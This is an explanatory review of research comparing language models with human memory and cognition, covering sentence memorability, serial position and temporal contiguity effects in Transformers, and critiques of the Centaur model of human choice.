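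The vectors came from Word2Vec, an older system that gives words similar vectors if they occur in similar contexts. Each vector has 300 numbers, which is a lot to fit with 576 words, so the researchers used ridge regression. It chooses the weights w that minimise the following quantity:

Σ (actual − predicted)² + λ × Σ w²

The second term penalises large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The regression predicted each word's memory scores after being fitted to all the other words. Its predictions correlated at 0.50 with recognition and 0.70 with recall, compared with 0.37 and 0.48 for a regression on six familiar word properties, such as concreteness and frequency.

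Word2Vec is much simpler than GPT-4 and gives a word the same vector in every sentence, so word memory can be predicted well without anything like a chat model. The prediction still requires information about meaning and human data that show how meaning relates to memory.

### Why distinctive meanings are easier to recognise

Fine-tuning and ridge regression learn this relationship from the data but do not explain it. Psychologists can instead start from a theory of memory and use a model only to measure what should matter according to that theory. Clark, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Meaning distinctiveness as a key predictor of sentence memorability*, with the same 2,500 sentences that Clark and colleagues later used.

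One hypothesis is based on the idea that memories are noisy. A person who reads a sentence stores an imperfect version of it, which becomes less accurate over time. When a sentence appears later, the person has to judge whether it is close enough to something in memory. A small error is enough to confuse sentences when many have nearly the same meaning, but even a damaged memory identifies the right sentence when few do. Distinctive sentences should therefore produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

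To measure distinctiveness, the researchers used Sentence-BERT, a relative of language models that produces one vector for a whole sentence and places sentences with similar meanings close together. The distance between two vectors depends on the angle between them:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of the vector a. For example, the distance between the two-number vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) is 0.2, and the distance between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1. If these three vectors represented the only sentences, the first sentence would have a distinctiveness of 0.6, the average of its distances to the other two. In the study, each sentence's distinctiveness was its average distance to a large collection of other sentences.

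Every sentence had six words, so length cannot explain the results. The McGovern Institute's *MIT cognitive scientists reveal why some sentences stand out from others* reports that each of the 500 participants, all native English speakers, saw about 1,000 sentences. Distinctive sentences had higher scores, and people recognised them faster. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for how common and memorable the individual words were. It was larger when the words were forgettable, as we would expect if ordinary words can combine into an unusual meaning.

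The false alarms test the theory more directly. People were more likely to mistake a new sentence for one they had read if an earlier sentence had a similar meaning or shared a content word with it. Distinctiveness therefore depends on what a person has just read as well as on language in general.

According to the McGovern Institute's article, meaning is the most important influence on memorability, and word memorability is a somewhat weaker predictor. In the regression that Clark, Tuckute and colleagues reported at a conference, the coefficients were about equal, at 0.31 for distinctiveness of meaning and 0.33 for word memorability. But word memorability may itself depend on meaning. Greta Tuckute, Kyle Mahowald and others found that people best recognise words that have one meaning and few synonyms, such as "pineapple" and "avalanche". They are worse at recognising "light", which has several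 meanings, and "happy", which has many synonyms.

Which sentences count as distinctive also depends on the model. The conference poster *Meaning distinctiveness predicts sentence memorability* (2025) lists the most distinctive sentence according to each of several systems. For Sentence-BERT it was "Texas steak dinner on a stick?", and for one layer of GPT-2 it was "I think it's overblown,' he said". A prediction from distinctiveness therefore tests the theory of memory and the vectors used to represent meaning together.

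### Does memorability belong to the item?

If recognition depends on similar items in memory, no sentence has a fixed memorability. Simpson, Wixted and Brady (2026) argue this in *Memorability as An Emergent Property*, against the common view that some items are memorable in themselves. They tested their theory with images, but it is about recognition in general.

They used REM, a long-established mathematical model of recognition in which a person compares a test item with everything in memory and asks how much more likely the resulting match would be if the item were old:

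evidence = P(match | item studied) / P(match | item not studied)

Suppose a studied face produces a good match 80% of the time. If 40% of unstudied faces match equally well, the evidence that the face was studied is 0.8/0.4, or 2. An unstudied face with an unusual tattoo might match that well only 1% of the time, so the evidence rises to 0.8/0.01, or 80. The tattoo helps because few other faces have one, even if it doesn't make the memory any stronger.

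In a simulation, the researchers gave 1,600 items random, meaningless features and ran 10,000 recognition experiments on random selections of them. Some items were consistently easier to recognise than others, just as in human data. Items that were less similar to the rest tended to be more memorable (the correlation between total similarity and memorability was −0.56). Consistent differences between items therefore don't prove that memorability is a property of each item.

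Supporters of fixed memorability can point out that photographs keep roughly the same memorability ranking whether people see them among scenes of the same kind or among mixed scenes. Simpson and colleagues also reproduced this result in their simulation. Adding similar items makes every item less distinctive, but an item that stands out in the whole collection usually still stands out within its own category.

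Their human experiment changed which images stood out. Participants saw images that earlier research had ranked from memorable to forgettable. For the most memorable image in each list, the researchers added eight similar ones, and they added none for the least memorable. The ranking tended to reverse, with a correlation of −0.50 between the old and new scores.

Such lists are artificial, so the researchers also drew lists at random from two specially assembled collections of 1,600 images. In the collection that kept the balance of the original database, the same features predicted good memory as before (a correlation of 0.84). In the other, which contained more of the kinds of images that had been rare, features that used to predict good memory tended to predict poor memory (−0.33). When the researchers made the images in a collection more equally distinctive, features predicted memory less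 well, but only by 27%. They attribute the remaining predictive power to imperfect measures of similarity, but some properties may also help memory in any context.

If the same holds for language, the olive oil sentence's score of 0.98 reflects how memorable it was among those particular sentences. It would probably do worse in a list of questions about cooking oils and sunburn. A model that receives only the sentence cannot take the list into account, however well it represents the meaning. Fine-tuning may partly compensate by teaching the model which kinds of sentences are rare in the collection. Clark and colleagues kept 75% of items for testing, but these came from the same collection as the training items, so the results do not show whether a fine-tuned model would succeed with a differently balanced collection. A good test would be a collection in which topics that were rare in the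 original are common, because the theory predicts that the same fine-tuned model should get many of its predictions backwards.

### Recalling a story

An item that is easy to recognise may be hard to recall. For the nouns that Aka and colleagues studied, the two kinds of memory correlated at only 0.09. Rare words, for example, tend to be easier to recognise but harder to recall. But Aka and colleagues also found that words from the same broad categories of meaning were easier both to recognise and to recall.

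Recall of connected text has been difficult to study at scale because someone has to write the stories and then compare every participant's retelling with the original. *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* used language models for both tasks. It also used text embeddings, which represent passages as vectors, to measure how close each clause was in meaning to the whole story. People were more likely to recall the clauses that were closer.

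Similarity helps here, whereas it hurt in the findings on distinctiveness, but the tasks are different. In a list of unrelated sentences, similar ones interfere with each other when the participant has to decide which of them appeared. When recalling a story, the participant has to produce the material, and many other clauses can serve as cues for a clause that is close to the overall meaning. A person who remembers only the gist could also reconstruct such a clause. A fitting context may help people remember garden-path sentences for similar reasons, although that experiment tested recognition rather than recall.

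No general rule, then, links the distance between vectors to good or poor memory. Whether a greater distance goes with better or worse memory depends on the task, and we need a theory of memory to predict which. The story result also depends on accurate scoring. If the language model too often counted central clauses as recalled because a vague retelling seemed to cover them, the relationship between centrality and recall would look stronger than it is.

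### Averages and items, ratings and vectors

The garden-path study's success is compatible with the failure of ratings for single items. Anyone could guess that a puzzling sentence is easier to remember after one that helps to explain it, and memory textbooks say the same. A model can reproduce this pattern from its training text and get the averages right even if it cannot predict which of two sentences in the same context people will remember. To show more than that, a study would have to compare the model's rating of each sentence with people's memory for it, separately within each context and with many more than 45 sentences. The judgments-of-learning study made such a comparison, but its results were too imprecise to rule out a modest success.

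The contrast between ratings and vectors comes from how a model's information is turned into a memorability score. GPT-4o-mini gave useless ratings when asked, but good ones after fine-tuning on 527 words or 625 sentences. That is too few examples to teach it what English words mean, so it must already have represented much of the relevant information. Fine-tuning taught it how to turn that information into a score. Ridge regression learns a similar mapping for Word2Vec. With distinctiveness, the researchers' theory specifies the mapping in advance, which makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

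In each of these successful cases, the vectors describe the material, and something else links them to human memory. A fine-tuned model can therefore help researchers choose sentences for an experiment, even though its score explains little about why people remember them. Distinctiveness predicts memory less well, but an experiment could refute the claim that it affects memory, for instance by changing which other sentences people read.

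## Do language models themselves remember and forget as people do?

A model can predict what people will remember without having a memory like theirs. In *Memory in humans and deep language models* (Raccah, Chen and colleagues, 2022), 50 people who had heard a short story and 50 who had not tried to guess each of its words from the few words before it. The gap between the two groups' guesses shows how much memory of the story helped. GPT-2's surprisal explained 17% of how much this gap varied from word to word, perhaps partly because predictable words are easy to guess without having heard the story. But GPT-2's attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier word, had almost no relation to what people remembered. To find out whether a model's memory resembles a person's, researchers have to give both the same memory tests.

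### Ten memory tests

In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tests to 50 native English speakers in the United States and to nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants repeated digits forwards and backwards, matched letters to ones shown up to three steps earlier, recognised repeated words, and tracked which city each person lived in as people moved. They also answered questions about a Wikipedia passage and about the order of events in a story, retold another story, found routes on a memorised map, and worked out how to make objects from memorised recipes.

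With ordinary instructions, all the models were close to perfect on every test. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated sequences of up to 20 without a mistake.

To compare the full range of human scores with a model's, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distributions:

W = ∫ |F_human(t) − F_model(t)| dt

F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. W is the smallest average distance that the scores in one set would have to move to match the distribution of the other. The researchers divided the scores by the range possible on each test and used 1 − W as their measure of "humanlikeness". For example, if digit spans can range from 0 to 20 and a model always scores 20, the human scores have to move up by an average of 13.12 digits to match it. W is then 13.12/20, or about 0.66, and humanlikeness is about 0.34.

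Telling the models to act like human participants did not change their humanlikeness on digit span. A reminder that people have limited memories and make mistakes helped a few models, raising one model's humanlikeness by 0.55. On the test about who lives where, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less human-like. Such instructions helped many models substantially only in retelling stories. GPT-5.4 became more human-like when it saw five people's complete results from the same test it was taking, but not when the results came from a different test of working memory.

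A memory module worked better. The model read the material, wrote notes in a store with room for four entries, and then answered from the notes alone. The limit comes from a well-known estimate that people can hold about four chunks in working memory. The module raised one model's humanlikeness on digit span by 0.61, to nearly 1. On questions about the Wikipedia passage, it raised Llama 3 8B's score by 0.29 but made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. Each entry can hold a whole summary, so a strong model may fit everything it needs into four entries.

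Similar scores can come from different kinds of forgetting. When models reminded of human limits got a digit sequence wrong, 87% of their answers still had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's wrong answers. These models typically changed one or two digits in the middle, whereas models with the module often left off the last digits. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for the reminded models and 94% for models with the module.

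Wang and colleagues then tested whether limiting a model's memory makes it more useful for choosing teaching materials. They wrote four versions of each of ten fictional biographies: one in simple language, one in harder language, one that repeated the key facts and one with irrelevant facts added. One hundred people each read a single version and answered questions about it from memory. The models predicted which of two texts people would remember better. Llama 3 8B with the module did best, agreeing with the human results on about 65% of pairs, compared with 47% without it and 50% expected from guessing.

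The gains were inconsistent across models, and the human results were also uncertain. With 100 readers for 40 texts, each text had only two or three readers on average, so even a perfect simulation of human memory would often disagree with the measured ranking. The module is also an added restriction, like the fading memory that other researchers built into networks to predict reading times, so we can learn little from its success about how the models remember without it.

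### Mistakes that models do make

Models make more mistakes when the items on a test are easy to confuse. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for seven known effects of human memory, mostly in GPT-4.1. One was the fan effect, in which a fact becomes harder to retrieve as a person learns more facts about the same thing. The model studied 980 invented pairs of objects and locations, then had to tell them from new combinations of the same items. As the number of pairs that shared an object or location rose from 1 to 20, the share of new combinations that the model mistook for studied pairs rose from 17% to 53%. It still recognised at least 97% of the pairs it had studied.

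Some of the other similarities are weaker. People who study "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing" often falsely remember "needle". GPT-4.1 accepted 11% of such related words as studied, compared with 5% of other new words, while the Llama and Mistral models accepted none. Cao and colleagues also count GPT-4.1's lower accuracy on longer lists as human-like, but they note that list length has little or no effect on people in well-controlled recognition experiments.

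Language models seem to handle proactive interference worse than people do. This is when old information gets in the way of newer information, as when a previous phone number makes it harder to recall the current one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) notes that people's recall usually stops getting much worse after a certain amount of interference, apparently because they can separate outdated information from what they are trying to remember. Instructing the models to do this had no meaningful effect, so they differ from people in more than memory capacity.

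### The beginning and end of a list

People recall the first and last items on a list better than those in the middle (the primacy and recency effects), so recall plotted against position forms a U-shaped curve. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (Janik, 2023) found the same curve in GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters. The model received up to 20 facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by filler text and the unfinished sentence "Paul has a". An answer counted as correct if "guitar" was the most probable noun.

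GPT-J also resembled people in other ways. Extra details about the guitar made it easier to retrieve, and repeating the list helped more after a gap. New facts about the same people reduced accuracy much more than filler that repeated "Humpty Dumpty" did.

Janik argued that models learn these patterns from text, because people write in ways that suit their own memories. The smallest Pythia model had no recency effect, although it represented word positions in the same way as the larger ones. GPT-J's accuracy also rose at first as more filler separated the facts from the question, which would be unexpected if its design simply favoured recent words. But both findings concern recency, and later research suggests that primacy can come from a model's design.

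*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found a U-shaped pattern of influence in untrained networks. Each word in these networks can draw only on itself and earlier words, and before training it gives them all about the same weight. In a three-word text, the first layer turns the second word's vector into an average of the first two words, and the third word's vector into an average of all three. The second layer averages these averages, so the first word is counted repeatedly and contributes 61% of the third word's vector, compared with 28% from the second word and 11% from the third.

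Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each word's vector forward and add it to what attention retrieves. If each new vector is half the old one and half the average, the three words contribute 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle word now has the least influence, even before any training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines these two features with how models represent position, and closely reproduces the influence of different positions in trained models.

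Influence differs from recall, however, and an untrained network cannot recall what Paul has. The recency effect in Chowdhury's theory also applies only to the very last word, whereas Janik's list ended well before the question. The theory therefore explains primacy better than the kind of recency Janik found.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained networks from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns to see what training adds. Networks that had to recall the whole list in any order usually started at the beginning. Networks that had to recall only the last few words developed a recency effect, and GPT-2 networks trained on both tasks produced the U-shaped curve. A larger Llama network trained on both tasks recalled almost everything, but tended to start from either end of the list. A recurrent network also showed primacy, while T5, which reads the list in both directions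 at once, did not.

Random lists do not reflect how people organise their writing, so the U-shaped curve does not require human text. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) reports primacy in another type of network trained on an artificial memory task. Janik may still be right that models trained on ordinary text learn recency from it, but a curve like people's does not show that they did, or that they remember as people do. The curve can also disappear when a test is too easy. GPT-4.1 recognised every studied word on 12-word lists, regardless of position, although people's curves are also flatter in recognition than in recall.

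### From one word to the next

The most direct claim that people and language models share a memory mechanism concerns the order in which people recall words. After recalling a word from a list, people tend to recall another that was near it on the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. Psychologists measure this with the conditional response probability, which is the number of times people made a jump of a given distance, or lag, divided by the number of times they could have made it. Going from the fifth word to the sixth is a lag of +1, and going back to the fourth is a lag of −1.

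The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this pattern with a mental context that changes gradually as a person studies the list:

new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

The parameter β sets how strongly each word changes the context, and ρ keeps the length of the context vector at 1. Suppose a list begins "light, cat, table, water" and β is 0.7, which makes ρ about 0.71. "Cat" then contributes 0.7 to the context of "table" and 0.5 to the context of "water". Recalling "cat" puts it back into the current context, which makes "table" the best match and "water" the next best. It can also bring back the context in which "cat" first appeared, which resembles the context of "light", so people sometimes recall an earlier word next. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and recall follows the exact order of the list.

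*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares this process with induction heads, the attention heads that let GPT-2 copy repeated passages. An induction head works with a head in an earlier layer. Suppose the four words appear in a prompt, and "cat" then appears again.

| Step | CMR, after recalling "cat" | Attention heads, at the second "cat" |
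|---|---|---|
| Look up the word | "Cat" retrieves the context in which it appeared | The earlier head finds the first "cat" and retrieves its position |
| Update the current state | The retrieved context mixes with the current one | The retrieved position joins the vector for the second "cat" |
| Find the next word | The new context retrieves words from similar contexts | The induction head uses the position to find "table" |
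| Produce a response | The best match becomes the most likely recall | "Table" becomes a more probable next word |

The mathematics is also similar. CMR stores the links from words to contexts in one matrix and the links from contexts back to words in another. Looking up a word f in the first matrix gives a weighted sum of the stored contexts:

retrieved context = Σ (f · fᵢ) × cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the context in which word fᵢ appeared, and f · fᵢ measures how similar fᵢ is to f. Attention also sums stored vectors, weighted by similarity. CMR's sum is exactly equivalent to linear attention, a simplified form. Standard attention first applies an exponential function to the similarities, which greatly magnifies large differences between them.

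Ji-An and colleagues then measured how attention varied with lag in 12 trained models, using repeated sequences of random tokens. They fitted four CMR parameters to each head's attention scores. For the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, the average squared error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with as many parameters. The values of β were in the same range as those fitted to people. In most of the models they tested, removing the 10% of heads that best fitted CMR reduced the ability to use earlier text for prediction more than removing random heads did.

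These fits do not show that the heads follow the steps in the table. CMR also fitted some heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current word instead of the word after it. And induction heads can also work without retrieving the position of the first "cat". The earlier head labels each word with the one before it, and the induction head finds "table" by looking for a word labelled "cat". Ji-An and colleagues say it is unclear whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger Transformers.

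### How the pattern develops

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch to see when the pattern appears. In one small model, the number of induction heads rose from 4 to 20 out of 144 over 4,000 training steps. The researchers showed their models 500 tokens in random order, followed by a repeat of one from the middle. After about 1,000 steps of training, the probability of the token that had originally come next rose about tenfold. Removing the roughly 5% of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated the effect.

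The learned pattern was much narrower than the human one. Attention fell off after the matching token roughly as e^(−lag/τ), with τ usually between 2 and 4 tokens. With a τ of 3.1, the tenth token after the match gets about 5% as much attention from this effect as the first. People's tendency to recall neighbouring items holds over a wide range of time scales. The heads also showed no gradual decline for tokens before the match, although people also jump backwards during recall.

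Larger models behave similarly. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) ran the same test on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. People most often jump to the next word, less often to the previous one, and less often still to words two ahead or two back. The chat versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma strongly favoured the next word but no other nearby word, while Llama showed little preference for any position. In Mistral, removing 100 induction heads cut the probability of the next word from about 4% to 1.4%, while removing 100 other heads raised it to 6.9%.

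In CMR's terms, these outputs look as if β were close to 1, yet Ji-An and colleagues found human-like values. They fitted CMR to attention scores before the exponential function is applied, which may explain part of the difference. The exponential gives a word about 150 times as much weight as one whose score is 5 points lower, so scores that decline gradually on either side of a word can produce a sharp preference for a single word.

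### Does a difference in capacity matter?

The gap between 7 digits and 20 doesn't by itself rule out a shared mechanism, since the same process can run with more or less capacity. Salvatore and Zhang (2025), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory*, matched CMR to an older type of translation network that combines a recurrent network with attention. They used the size of the network's internal state to represent working memory capacity. Smaller networks relied more on retrieving earlier contexts but used the same equations as larger ones.

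Salvatore and Zhang argue that the match helps explain why human memory uses context. Engineers who wanted better translations arrived at a similar design without trying to imitate people, so it may be an efficient way to search memory. But this also makes the match less informative about whether language models resemble people in particular. If translation networks and Transformers both fit, the match may reflect a general way of finding stored information by similarity.

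Human memory is easier to recognise by its failures than by its successes. The context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory adds every new association to the same two matrices and lets neighbouring contexts overlap, so nearby words compete during recall. A Transformer keeps separate vectors for every token in its context window and can put nearly all its attention on one of them. The step-by-step correspondence between the two models leaves out this difference, which may help explain both the Transformer's greater capacity and its sharper preference for the next word.

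A stricter test would use CMR, with parameters fitted to people, to predict a language model's mistakes. A language model that failed to retrieve the right word should tend to produce a nearby word from the list, sometimes an earlier one. Mistral, Qwen and Gemma showed no general preference for nearby words, which counts against this prediction.

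## Does training a language model on human choices make it a model of the mind?

Fine-tuning on human data made language models better at predicting memorability and garden-path effects. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the same method to a large part of experimental psychology. They say the resulting model, Centaur, can predict and simulate human behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language". They present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, which would cover learning, memory, decision-making and the rest of the mind.

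Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, called Centaur the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject" in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. But O'Grady (2025) reported in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that several other cognitive scientists doubted that Centaur mimics human thinking or that its results would generalise.

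### Psychology experiments as text

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. The researchers rewrote each person's session as a text that gives the instructions, then lists what the person saw, chose and received on every trial. In the text for a game with two slot machines, for example, you press C and get −8 points, then press B and get 0 points.

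Centaur is based on Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers left those parameters unchanged and trained small additions called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a large matrix W, the same layer of Centaur computes:

output = XW + α × XL₁L₂

L₁ reduces the input to eight numbers and L₂ expands them again, so the two matrices need few parameters. The number α sets how much they contribute. Together, the adapters add only 0.15% to the size of Llama, and training them took about five days on one graphics processor. Only the tokens that recorded a human response counted in training, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not the wording of instructions.

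The researchers scored Centaur by the average surprisal of the choices people made, using natural logarithms. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. They tested it on the 10% of participants held out of training and on experiments not in the training data.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
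| Familiar task, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. The new cover story used magic carpets instead of spaceships that travel to planets. Centaur also scored better than Llama in six further experiments, although in one the difference could be due to chance. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions or to reason predicted people's behaviour no better than the original, so the improvement came from the human data and not from fine-tuning in general.

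### How strong was the competition?

The specialised models are equations that psychologists developed for particular tasks. For example, the Rescorla–Wagner model describes how people learn the value of an option from rewards, and prospect theory describes how they weigh gains, losses and probabilities. According to Binz and colleagues, Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

The details make this less impressive. The preprint *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) lists scores for 40 types of experiment but has a specialised model for only 32 of them. The specialised model scores better in two of those, a slot-machine game called the horizon task and judgements of grammar. The grammar model is just a lookup table of how often people gave each answer at each point in the test.

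Some of the models Centaur beat were very weak. In a gardening task, where people accept or reject trees and learn which kinds grow well, the specialised model scored 0.91 (lower is better), which is worse than tossing a coin. For digit span, the comparison model uses the correct digit and how often people give each response when that digit is correct. It contains no theory of forgetting, so Centaur's better score (0.55 against 0.94) is weak evidence that it remembers as people do.

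The specialised models also had to use one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the models at a disadvantage, since psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately. For the new experiments, the parameters came from the most similar experiment in the training data. The model in the third row of the table had been fitted to a game with two slot machines. When tested on a game with three, it did only slightly better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

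Very little of the evidence concerns reading. None of the 40 types of experiment measures reading times, and Binz and colleagues say the data mostly cover learning and decision-making, though they plan to add psycholinguistics. They did use the internal vectors of Centaur and Llama to predict the brain activity of five people who had read 1,000 short sentences. Fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007.

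Centaur has also predicted response times, but only for choices. Binz and colleagues used the entropy of its predictions, because people take longer to choose when they are less certain. Regressions with Centaur's entropy explained 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that entropy is calculated from the choice probabilities. A model that predicts choices better should therefore predict response times better, even if nothing in it corresponds to the time people spend thinking.

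### What earlier choices give away

When Centaur predicts a choice, its input includes all of that person's earlier choices. These can improve the prediction a great deal, even if the model has learned nothing about the task.

Suppose a person plays two slot machines and repeats the previous choice 90% of the time, switching mainly when a machine stops paying. A model that ignores the rewards and always gives the previous choice a probability of 0.9 will score:

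−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

This is far better than the 0.69 for guessing. The model has learned that the person tends to repeat choices, but it does not explain why the person sometimes switches, which the experiment was designed to find out.

Binz and colleagues found signs of such an effect themselves. In two experiments, they estimated the noise ceiling, the best fit a model could achieve given how inconsistent people are. In one experiment people chose between gambles, and in the other between money now and more money later. Centaur's fit was well above the estimated ceiling, because the standard estimate treats every choice as independent of the others. When the researchers showed Centaur each choice without the earlier ones, its fit fell to about half the ceiling and was no better than the specialised models' fit. Its whole lead over those models in these two experiments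 therefore depended on seeing the earlier choices, although the unfamiliar format may also have lowered its fit, since Centaur was trained on complete sessions.

Xie and Zhu similarly conclude, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that much of Centaur's advantage over specialised models comes from the way people's choices depend on their previous ones. They separated the description of the task from the record of choices. Without the description, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing.

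A person's earlier choices can reveal their attitude to risk. Someone who prefers 3 points for certain to an 80% chance of 4 points will probably prefer a safe option next time. Prospect theory can represent this attitude, but only if its parameters can differ between people. In the slot-machine games, the specialised model already included a tendency to repeat the last choice, and Centaur still did better (0.30 against 0.42 in the game with two machines). Repetition at the average rate therefore cannot explain Centaur's lead, but differences between people in how often they repeat might. Researchers could test this by letting the specialised models adjust to each person's earlier choices too.

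### Taking the instructions away

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on understanding the task. They took the four tasks where it most outperformed specialised models, including the gardening task, and made three altered versions of the text. The first removed the instructions, the second kept only the keys people had pressed, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time.

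Without instructions, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. It also did so when instructed to answer J, although following that instruction should have ruined its predictions. Given only the sequence of keys, it outperformed them in two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

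However, each of the three changes made Centaur's predictions significantly worse in every task, so Centaur does use the information that Liu and Ding removed. They also chose four tasks in which the specialised models were easy to beat. Even Llama without fine-tuning had beaten these models in all four, and random guessing would have beaten them in the gardening task. Centaur could therefore lose much of its accuracy and still outperform them.

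The three changes are also not equally informative. A text without instructions can still reveal the task, for example by telling the participant how many points a rejected tree would have earned. When the instruction is to answer J, the rest of the text still shows that the person pressed other keys, so anyone asked to predict that person's next choice would sensibly ignore the instruction. The bare sequence of keys is the cleanest test, and Centaur's success with it in two tasks shows that some of its lead does not depend on what those tasks are about.

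### Letting the model play by itself

A model that imitates a participant should also be able to take part in an experiment on its own. In a free-running simulation, the model makes every choice itself and continues from the text of its own choices and rewards. The model that repeats its previous choice 90% of the time fails this test because it switches as often as the person does, but at random. Over many runs, it picks the better machine only half the time.

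Binz and colleagues ran such simulations in three tasks. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the human average of 52.8, and seemed to explore uncertain options about as much as people do. In a second task, people choose a spaceship that usually flies to the same planet, then look for treasure there. Some people plan using what they know about where the ships go, others repeat whatever was last rewarded, and some do both. Separate runs of Centaur showed the same mixture. In a third task, Centaur correctly predicted people's actions in economic games 64% of the time, but an artificial player's actions only 35% of the time. Human participants had also predicted other people better than the artificial player.

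Namazova and colleagues obtained worse results in three tasks, one of which was again the horizon task. In this task, the experimenter dictates a player's first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six freely. People explore more when they have six, because they can still profit from what they learn. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played by itself, the number of remaining choices did not affect its exploration the way it affects people's. Its average reward could still be similar to theirs, since different ways of playing can earn the same number of points. The two studies therefore disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

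The clearest gap between prediction and simulation appeared in a reversal task. One slot machine pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. People usually change machines several rounds after the swap. Centaur predicted the choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it made its own choices, it adapted only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it switched back and forth almost at random. Llama, without any training on human choices, adapted more clearly. A learning model, not real participants, generated the choices being predicted, so the test does not compare Centaur directly with people.

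A likely reason is that Centaur always had a human record to continue during training. A model that has learned to rely on earlier choices does well when a person makes them, because the person notices when the machines swap. When the model makes the choices itself, a few accidental repetitions can lead to more and more of them.

The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data. People sort cards by colour, shape or number and must infer the rule from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people did. A specialised model did better at both prediction and simulation. It had been fitted to other people's results on the same test, but a general model of cognition should not need that advantage.

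### Participant or reader?

In their preprint, Binz and colleagues say Centaur meets nine of the psychologist Allen Newell's twelve criteria for a unified theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, argue that Centaur is not even general. They define a task by its instructions, the goals of whoever performs it and the exact procedure that person or system follows. People follow different procedures when they memorise digits and when they choose between gambles. Centaur always reads the beginning of a text and predicts how it continues, so by this definition its 160 experiments are all the same task.

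This argument depends heavily on how Orr and colleagues define a task. If the procedure is part of the task, any system that applies one procedure to everything has only one task, however varied its abilities. A supporter of unified theories might reply that such a theory should look for one procedure behind many abilities. But however we define a task, Orr and colleagues are right that Centaur is in the position of someone reading about an experiment. This explains why the instruction to answer J had so little effect, and why good predictions did not guarantee good play.

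Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Memory is an obvious example, since Centaur has the same large context window as other Transformers. Bowers and colleagues report that it behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. They also argue that researchers have not put Centaur through severe tests, so it is unclear whether it reproduces many of the effects that matter to psychological theory.

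Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure how plausible Centaur is as a model of the mind, using the spaceship task. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines three parts:

plausibility = 0.5 × structure + 0.25 × generality + 0.25 × match with human performance

Centaur scored 0.17, 0.37 and 0.96 on the three parts, for a total of 0.42. The structure score is low because Centaur does not adjust its parameters after each reward, has no human-like limit on memory and, according to the researchers, does not explicitly calculate where each spaceship is likely to lead. They inferred the last point from its general design, and only examining the network could show whether its vectors contain such a calculation. The exact total means little, because changing the scoring weights by up to 30% moved it between 0.32 and 0.51.

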